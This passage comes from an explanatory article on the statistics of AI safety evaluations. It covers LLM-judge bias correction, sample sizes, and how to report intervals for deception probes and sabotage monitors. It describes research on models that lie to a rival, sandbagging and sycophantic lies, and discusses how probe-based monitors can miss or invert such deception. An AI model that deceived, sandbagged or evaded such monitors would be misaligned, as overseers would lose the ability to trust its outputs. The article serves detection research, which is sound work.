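*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) uses this formula to show that the raw result is generally biased. For example, if 10% of dialogues are deceptive, q₁ = 90% and q₀ = 95%, the judge will flag 13.5% of dialogues on average. With 200 dialogues, a typical interval would be 8.8% to 18.2%, which includes the true 10%. With 2,000 dialogues, it would narrow to 12.0% to 15.0% and exclude the true rate.

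Wrong labels also distort a probe's measured accuracy, in either direction. If 24 of the 480 labels in the invented benchmark were wrong, a probe that was really right on 408 rows (85%) would score 80% if it was right on all 24 mislabeled rows, and 90% if it was wrong on all of them. The second case is more likely when the probe and the judge rely on the same misleading cues.

### Correcting the judge with human labels

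*Prediction-powered inference*, introduced by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combines many judge labels with a small number of human ones. In the deception example, it could work like this:

1. The judge labels 2,000 dialogues and flags 13.5% of them.
2. The researcher draws another 200 dialogues at random from the same source, and both the judge and human reviewers label them.
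3. The reviewers find 20 deceptive dialogues. The judge flags 18 of these and 9 honest ones, so it overestimates the rate by (27 − 20)/200, or 3.5 points.
4. The researcher subtracts this from 13.5% and gets 10%.

The interval has to allow for uncertainty in the correction as well as in the judge's average. If f is the judge's label and Y the human label, each 1 for deceptive and 0 for honest, the standard error is

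SE = √(Var(f − Y)/n + Var(f)/N),

where n is 200 and N is 2,000. This gives a margin of 3.5 points. The first term accounts for most of it, so adding more judge labels would help little.

If the judge is poor, this method can be less precise than using the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the judge a weight λ, estimated from the data:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on the 2,000 − judge's average on the 200).

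A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. The best weight here is about 0.6.

| Method | Estimate (true value 10%) | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 judge labels | 13.5% | 1.5 points |
| 200 human labels | 10% | 4.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 10% | 3.5 points |
| With a weight of 0.6 | 10% | 2.9 points |

The last result is as precise as one from about 400 human labels. Arawjo suggests that a judge is worth using if the squared correlation between its labels and human labels is at least 0.4, and not if it is below 0.2. In this example, the squared correlation is 0.56.

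The same method can correct a probe's accuracy. The researcher replaces f with whether the probe's prediction matches the judge's label, and Y with whether the prediction matches the reviewers' label. If several rows share a question, the researcher should sample whole questions and use clustered variances.

Choosing the human-labelled dialogues at random is essential. If reviewers checked only the 27 dialogues that the judge had flagged, they would find 9 errors, all in the same direction. The correction would be 33 points, and the estimated rate of deception would be −20%. Reviewing only difficult cases also gives the wrong correction. Arawjo advises collecting at least 30 human labels for each condition, and using separate examples to improve the judge's prompt. The method treats the human labels as correct, so it can't correct mistakes made by careless reviewers.

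*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) instead estimates q₁ and q₀ from human labels and then solves the earlier formula for θ. Fiedler warns that estimating these error rates once and reusing them for every model can reverse a comparison if the judge grades one model's answers less accurately. He measured a judge's quality as q₁ + q₀ − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect labels. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. In his study, sharing error rates between models led to a confident conclusion that one model was worse when it was actually better.

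### Why high agreement is not enough

Many researchers check that a judge agrees with people on a small sample, then run statistical tests on its uncorrected scores. Arawjo simulated this for comparisons with no true difference, where a test should give false positives 5% of the time. With biased judges and ratings on a five-point scale, the false-positive rate was highest when common measures of agreement were between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers often call "almost perfect". The rate returned to 5% only when agreement exceeded 0.99.

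A judge's small bias can produce a clear difference that looks real when the judge makes few random errors, probably because there is less noise to hide the bias. Unbiased judges did not cause this problem in the simulations. For yes-or-no labels, better agreement reduced the risk, but a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (a measure of agreement corrected for chance) could still come with about 37% false positives.

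Arawjo also demonstrated the problem with 860 real student essays on four topics. Six judges' average scores agreed substantially with human scores, but a test on the judges' averages found a significant difference in quality between topics (p = 0.0002). The human scores for all the essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). A correction based on 30 human-scored essays per topic raised the p-value to 0.31. In 300 repetitions with different random sets of human-scored essays, the corrected test found a significant difference 5% of the time.

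### When the data changes

The 2026 replication of Apollo Research's lie-detection study also tested how well probes transfer between datasets. It used five language models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and three datasets, on roleplaying, insider trading and *sandbagging* (deliberately underperforming on a test). When the researcher tested probes on held-out dialogues from their training dataset, each model's average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91. In 30 tests on a different dataset from the one used for training, the average was 0.468.

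Probes trained on roleplaying ranked the sandbagging data in reverse, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273. The standard errors were only 0.012 to 0.016, so even the mildest reversal was 14 standard errors from chance. They correctly describe how much the AUROC would vary with other sandbagging dialogues, but an interval computed from the roleplaying data would not have revealed the reversal. Reversing the scores would have raised the AUROCs to between 0.73 and 0.84, but the researcher would have needed labelled sandbagging examples to know to do this.

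The result doesn't contradict Apollo's findings on a 70-billion-parameter model. That model wrote all the responses, and the smaller models only processed them. The datasets also differed in format, since roleplaying used free-form dialogue and sandbagging used multiple-choice answers. Within the sandbagging data, even the smallest model's probe had an AUROC of at least 0.99, which suggests that some feature of the format may have revealed the labels.

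*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how a reversal can happen. In its experiment, a language model learned to report a secret bit (0 or 1) truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In ally conversations, the true bit and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could learn either. In rival conversations they are always opposite, and that probe had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit. A probe trained on both kinds had an AUROC of 1.000, so the truth was still in the activations. A score below chance therefore doesn't show that a model has hidden or lost the truth.

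In another of Jayabahu's tests, two probes each had perfect accuracy on held-out ally conversations, but on the same rival conversations, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986. Error bars for the ally conversations could not have shown this difference.

Transfer also depends on how researchers build the probe. In the workshop paper *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) used Apollo's datasets with Llama-3.1-8B, one of the five models in the replication. Their probe trained on roleplaying had an AUROC of 0.606 on sandbagging, compared with 0.157 in the replication. They used a deeper layer and rescaled the activations, but it isn't clear which difference mattered. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that depth can make this kind of difference. In some early layers, probes trained on simple factual statements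 ranked negated statements almost perfectly in reverse, but in middle layers the probes worked on them.

### Evidence for and against transfer

Using a larger model doesn't remove the problem. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* tested probes on a 70-billion-parameter model. Probes trained on one kind of truth, such as facts or logic, worked well on the others but had AUROCs of only about 0.55 on *sycophantic* lies, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user. Probes trained on all the kinds of data together worked well on each. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained on one question-answering task generally fail on others.

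*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) reported that truth probes transfer between datasets, especially after training on statements and their opposites. Garg's text baseline makes wording an unlikely explanation for this transfer. Probes trained on number comparisons reached 97% on statements about Spanish–English translations, while a text classifier trained on the same comparisons scored 49%.

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on artificial conversations to recognise high-stakes situations, such as requests for medical advice. On six outside datasets, the probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models, but the best probe detected only 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false-alarm rate. Adding 32 examples from the new setting improved performance considerably.

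Changing only the topic is a weaker test than changing the format. A deception probe in *Rift* (2026) had an AUROC of 1.000 in all six transfers between topics, but the paper notes that the probe may have learned the template that the examples shared.

### Treating datasets as the sample

A claim that a probe detects deception covers many kinds of deception, so the number of datasets matters as well as the number of rows. *Random-effects meta-analysis*, which Garg uses as a test problem, describes this with two variances. Each dataset's result varies around the overall average with variance

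σ² + τ²,

where σ is the standard error within the dataset and τ is the standard deviation of the true results across datasets. Adding rows reduces σ but not τ.

Yoo and Skapars tested their roleplaying-trained probe on three datasets and got AUROCs of 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606. The average is 0.729, with a standard deviation of 0.135. Treating the datasets as a random sample gives a standard error of 0.135/√3, or 0.078. The 95% t value for three datasets is 4.30, so the margin is 0.34 and the interval runs from 0.39 to 1.07. This interval includes 0.5, so the results don't establish whether the probe would beat chance on average across such datasets. If each AUROC had a standard error of 0.02 from sampling rows, even an unlimited number of rows would shrink the margin by only about 1%.

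More datasets would help much more. If the standard deviation stayed the same, the margins would be:

| Datasets | t value | Margin for the average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | 1.22 |
| 3 | 4.30 | 0.34 |
| 6 | 2.57 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 2.09 | 0.06 |

Even three may be an overcount of the independent datasets here, because two of the datasets are about insider trading. The 30 transfer tests in the replication are the six possible transfers between three datasets, repeated on five models that processed the same text, so they don't amount to 30 independent datasets. The error bars of McKenzie and colleagues reflect three training runs, so they don't include uncertainty from the choice of datasets either.

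Someone deploying a monitor usually cares about its performance in one new setting rather than its average across many. With 20 datasets and the same standard deviation, the 95% range for the AUROC on a new dataset would still be the average plus or minus 0.29.

The main objection to these calculations is that datasets, like benchmark questions, are rarely a random sample. The available ones may be easier or more alike than the situations in which a monitor will be used. With only three datasets, reporting each result separately and highlighting the worst is more informative than relying on an average. If researchers want to train on several datasets, they can hold out each one in turn, as grouped cross-validation does with whole questions. Good results after training on every dataset don't show how the probe would do on a new one.

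## Planning and reporting a safety claim

Before writing any questions, researchers can work out how many a study needs. The number depends on the claim they hope to make, because showing that a probe beats chance takes far less data than showing that a monitor almost never fails.

### How many questions to write

For a frozen probe tested on new questions, the number of questions needed is

n = (1.96 × s/margin)²,

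where s is the standard deviation of the question scores. In the invented truthfulness benchmark s is 0.265, so a margin of 3 points takes (1.96 × 0.265/0.03)², or about 300 questions. The existing 120 questions give a margin of 4.7 points.

Adding answer options to existing questions usually takes less work than writing new questions, but it reduces uncertainty much less. The table assumes 85% accuracy and an intra-question correlation of 0.4 throughout.

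| Questions | Options per question | Rows | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 4 | 480 | 2.42 points | 4.7 points |
| 120 | 8 | 960 | 2.25 points | 4.4 points |
| 240 | 2 | 480 | 1.93 points | 3.8 points |
| 240 | 4 | 960 | 1.71 points | 3.4 points |
| 300 | 4 | 1,200 | 1.53 points | 3.0 points |

Even an unlimited number of options for each of the 120 questions would only reduce the margin to 4.0 points, so a 3-point margin requires new questions.

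Researchers have to guess s before the study, and can base the guess on a pilot or a similar benchmark. A cross-validated result needs more questions, because its error bar must also cover variation in training. With the covariances assumed earlier, the margin for 120 questions was 6.3 points. If the variance keeps falling in inverse proportion to the number of questions, a 3-point margin would take about 530 questions.

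Miller advises against lowering a language model's *temperature*, the setting that controls how random its answers are, just to shrink the error bar. Suppose again that the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. At temperature zero the model gives its likelier answer every time, so it always gets the same half of the questions right and the other half wrong. This triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance with one answer per question was already 1/4, so lowering the temperature doesn't reduce it, and the researcher can no longer reduce it by sampling more answers per question.

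### The smallest difference a benchmark can detect

*Power* is the chance that a study will find a significant result when a real difference of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. At the 5% significance level, this requires a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors. An estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant. Because 20% of estimates fall at least 0.84 standard errors below the true difference, the true difference must be 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors from zero for the other 80% to be significant.

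Monitors A and B judged the same 120 questions, and the standard error of the difference between them was 3.6 points. The comparison could therefore reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more. If the true gap equalled the observed 7.5 points, the chance of a significant result was only slightly better than even. If the true gap was 3 points, the chance was about 13%, and any significant result in A's favour would have shown a gap of at least 7 points, more than twice the true gap. Significant results from underpowered studies therefore tend to overestimate the true difference.

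Miller's version of the calculation gives the number of questions directly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B)/δ².

Here δ is the difference to detect, and ω² is the variance across questions of the gap between the two models' average scores on each question. As before, σ² is the within-question variance and K is the number of answers per question. In his example, the models' answers have no randomness and ω² is 1/9, so detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions. He concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. That target is sensible for ranking similar language models, but many safety claims concern larger differences. With the same ω², 120 questions are enough to detect an 8.5-point difference.

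The formula also shows when extra answers are worthwhile. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from about 13 points to 7.5.

### Planning to find no failures

By the rule of three, a team needs about 3,000 independent trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 0.1%. If one trial fails, the team needs about 4,740 trials in total.

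A good monitor can easily fail this test. If its true failure rate is 0.05%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure. To have an 80% chance, it would need a true failure rate of about one in 13,000. All 3,000 trials also have to be separately chosen scenarios, so almost no hand-written benchmark could support this claim.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

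Many safety claims concern a minimum or a maximum, so they need a one-sided bound. If the estimate's error follows a bell curve, the one-sided 95% bound is 1.645 standard errors from the estimate. If the invented probe was frozen, its 85% accuracy supports a claim of at least 81.0%. If the 85% came from cross-validation, with a standard error of 3.2 points, the bound is 79.7%, which is too low to support a claim of at least 80%. Researchers have to choose a one-sided bound in advance, as with zero-failure results.

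| Claim | Bound | What to count | Fair wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probe beats chance | Permutation p-value, with a lower bound on accuracy | Question groups | "The activations contain some information about these labels." |
| Monitor A beats monitor B | Lower bound on the paired difference | Questions that both monitors judged | "A was 7.5 points more accurate than B on the same 120 questions (95% interval 0.1 to 14.6)." |
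| The monitor catches at least 90% of attacks at 1% false alarms | Lower bound on detection and upper bound on false alarms, at a threshold fixed in advance | Independent attacks, and independent harmless cases | "At this threshold, the detection rate is at least 90% and the false-alarm rate at most 1%, each with 95% confidence." |
| No failures were found | Upper bound on the failure rate | Independently chosen scenarios | "The monitor missed none of 60 attacks, so its miss rate on such attacks is below 4.9% with 95% confidence." |

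The third claim needs more attacks than it seems to. If a monitor catches 20 out of 20 attacks, the lower bound on its catch rate is only 86%, so no result from 20 attacks can support a claim of 90%. That claim requires at least 29 attacks with no misses, or 46 with one. But a monitor with a true catch rate of 95% would catch all 29 only 23% of the time. To have about an 80% chance of supporting the claim with such a monitor, the researchers need around 180 attacks, and the monitor may miss up to 11 of them.

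To support the false-alarm half of the claim, the researchers need at least 299 harmless transcripts with no false alarms. If the monitor's true false-alarm rate is 0.5%, they need about 1,950 transcripts for an 80% chance of success, with up to 12 false alarms allowed. They don't have to correct for making two tests, because the claim requires the monitor to pass both. That requirement also lowers the overall chance of success to about 65%.

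### Which error costs more

Missing an attack is usually worse than raising a false alarm, but false alarms are far more common. Suppose one transcript in 10,000 contains sabotage, and lowering a monitor's threshold would raise its detection rate from 90% to 95% and its false-alarm rate from 1% to 2%. In a million transcripts, the monitor would catch five more cases, and reviewers would have to read about 10,000 more harmless transcripts. The change is worthwhile if catching one more case justifies 2,000 extra reviews. It might be if the monitor is looking for theft of a model's weights, but probably not if it is looking for rude replies. Accuracy would fall by about one point either way, so a paper that reports only accuracy doesn't give readers enough information to judge whether the change is worthwhile.

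Which error is worse depends on the claim being tested. The usual settings allow a 5% chance of a false positive and a 20% chance of missing a real effect. When researchers test whether a monitor meets a standard, the 5% limits the risk of approving a bad monitor, which is probably the worse mistake. But when they test whether a model has a dangerous tendency, the 5% limits the risk of reporting a tendency the model doesn't have, while the risk of overlooking a real danger is 20%. To reduce that risk, they can plan for higher power or accept more false positives. They can also report an upper bound on how often the behaviour occurs, even if the result is not significant, so that readers don't mistake a weak test for evidence of safety.

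### Do wide intervals suppress early results?

One objection to this advice is that it could discourage useful early work. Someone who has found 20 good examples of sabotage can't honestly report a narrow interval, and reviewers may dismiss a wide one. If researchers waited until they had 180 examples, other teams would learn much later about a promising method or a worrying failure.

The objection is a good argument against requiring narrow intervals for publication, but not against reporting wide ones. Other teams can see from an interval of 76% to 99% that a new monitor is worth testing further. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that INESIA, the French AI evaluation institute, similarly recommends that teams with few resources start with light tests to see whether there is a signal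 worth pursuing, and make the limitations clear in any report.

Small studies are also better at revealing bad monitors than at certifying good ones. If a monitor caught 90% of attacks, it would miss four or more out of ten only 1.3% of the time. Ten attacks can therefore be enough to refute a claim of 90% detection, but 20 are too few to establish it, even if the monitor catches them all. Reporting honest intervals therefore shouldn't delay early warnings about bad monitors, which are the results that matter most.

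### What official guidance recommends

Government institutes agree that evaluators should report uncertainty, but they give little advice on how to calculate it for small datasets. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft of voluntary practices, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. One of the draft's three parts covers analysing and reporting results. Another NIST report, by Keller and colleagues, recommends that evaluators state which kind of accuracy they are estimating and disclose the assumptions of their statistical model.

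In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), the Canadian AI Safety Institute proposes that almost all evaluations include confidence intervals. As an example, it gives a 95% interval of 74% to 89% for a model that answers 83 out of 100 questions correctly. These figures match the Wilson interval rather than the usual formula, which gives 76% to 90%.

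The post then compares this model with one that scores 87, and suggests that because their intervals overlap, there may be no statistical reason to think either is better. That conclusion is right, but overlapping intervals don't establish it. If both models answered the same questions, the strongest possible evidence for the second would be that they differed on only four questions and it got all four right. Even then, the exact McNemar p-value would be 0.125.

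NAAIMES, an international network of ten members including the UK, the US, Canada, Japan and the European Union, published the joint guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in July 2026. The guidance recommends reporting standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals, and using power analysis where possible to choose the number of test items. It also recommends adjusting prompts and settings on data separate from the final test, and describes failure to do so as one of the most common and consequential mistakes.

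NAAIMES suggests starting with 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation, but describes these percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of items usually matters more. The split would be a poor choice for the invented 120-question benchmark because it would leave only 24 to 36 questions for the final test, with a margin of 9 to 11 points. Choosing settings inside the training folds makes better use of such a small dataset.

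NAAIMES also suggests worst-case statistics for risk assessment. These need error bars too, because the worst of several noisy results tends to look worse than the true worst case. Picking the best of many layers causes the same bias in the other direction. If a monitor's true detection rate is 90% in each of 14 scenarios, and researchers run 50 independent episodes in each, the lowest observed rate will average about 83%.

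The guidance mainly covers automated tests of what models can do. It excludes red-teaming, AI agents, tests of how models are inclined to behave, and the interpretation of results, which leaves out much of AI safety research. Arawjo criticises official guidelines for requesting intervals without recommending methods for small samples or for scores from a language-model judge. That criticism seems fair, because a researcher could follow the guidance and still report a bootstrap interval of zero width.

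In AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the institutes agreed that reporting templates help others reproduce results and that non-specialists should be able to understand the headline findings. They left open how flexible the templates should be.

### Error bars in system cards

AI developers publish test results for new models in launch posts and in documents called *system cards*. Any error bars usually show one standard error, but the labelling varies. According to *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Google DeepMind reported the accuracy of a mathematics system plus or minus its standard error, while the research group Epoch AI labels the bars in an interactive chart as standard errors in only two of the chart's views.

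Descriptions in the text can be just as unclear. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 describes the model's net accuracy on factual questions as slightly below Mythos 5's, but "within error bars". This sensibly avoids treating a small gap as a real decline, but readers can't tell from the phrase whether the bars are standard errors or 95% intervals, or whether they apply to each score or to the difference.

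A usable label fits in one line, such as "95% Wilson intervals over 120 questions, with one prompt and one judge". The prompt and judge counts matter because standard intervals ignore variation from prompt wording, temperature and the choice of judge (Messing, 2026, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*). Coverage then gets worse as the dataset grows, because the interval narrows around a score that would change with a different prompt or judge.

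### A model report for the invented benchmark

Suppose the developers of the invented probe used 10-fold cross-validation and chose the layer inside each training set. They could report the study like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Linear probes trained this way can label answers to new questions of the same kind |
| Data | 120 questions, 480 rows, two true and two false options per question |
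| Grouping unit | The question |
| Split | Ten folds of 12 whole questions |
| Selection | 32 layers compared by 5-fold cross-validation inside each training set, which also fixed the direction and threshold |
| Accuracy | 408 of 480 rows (85%) |
| Errors | 34 of 240 false options passed as true, 38 of 240 true options flagged as false |
| Interval | 78.7% to 91.3%, two-sided, 95%, with the method and number of repetitions |
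| What the interval covers | The choice of questions, for both training and testing |
| What it leaves out | Wrong labels, other question writers, other formats, other language models |
| Surface baseline | A text classifier on the same folds labelled 336 rows correctly (70%), 15 points fewer than the probe (95% interval 9 to 21, clustered by question, without variation from training) |
| Released data | Scores for all 480 rows |

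This interval relies on the covariances assumed earlier, which a real team couldn't know. The team would instead use one of the methods for cross-validated results, and its interval might well be wider. The two error rates also need their own clustered intervals.

The released file needs one line per row, with the question number, the correct label, the fold, the chosen layer, and the scores of the probe and the text classifier. Other researchers could then group the rows differently, try other thresholds, or make a paired comparison with their own probe. None of this requires the text of the questions, so researchers can publish the scores even when the questions are dangerous or when publishing them could let future models train on the test. For such datasets, the Canadian institute recommends describing how the evaluators created and validated the data, possibly with artificial examples.

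Most readers will only see one sentence of all this. A poor version would be:

> Our probe detects false answers with 85.0 ± 1.6% accuracy (n = 480).

The arithmetic is correct, but the unlabelled 1.6 is one standard error, calculated as if all 480 rows were independent. A reader who took it for a 95% margin would think the result about four times as precise as it is. The sentence also gives no hint that wording alone gets 70%. A better version is only slightly longer:

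> In cross-validation on 120 questions, linear probes labelled 85% of answers correctly (95% interval 79% to 91%), compared with 70% for a classifier that used only the wording.
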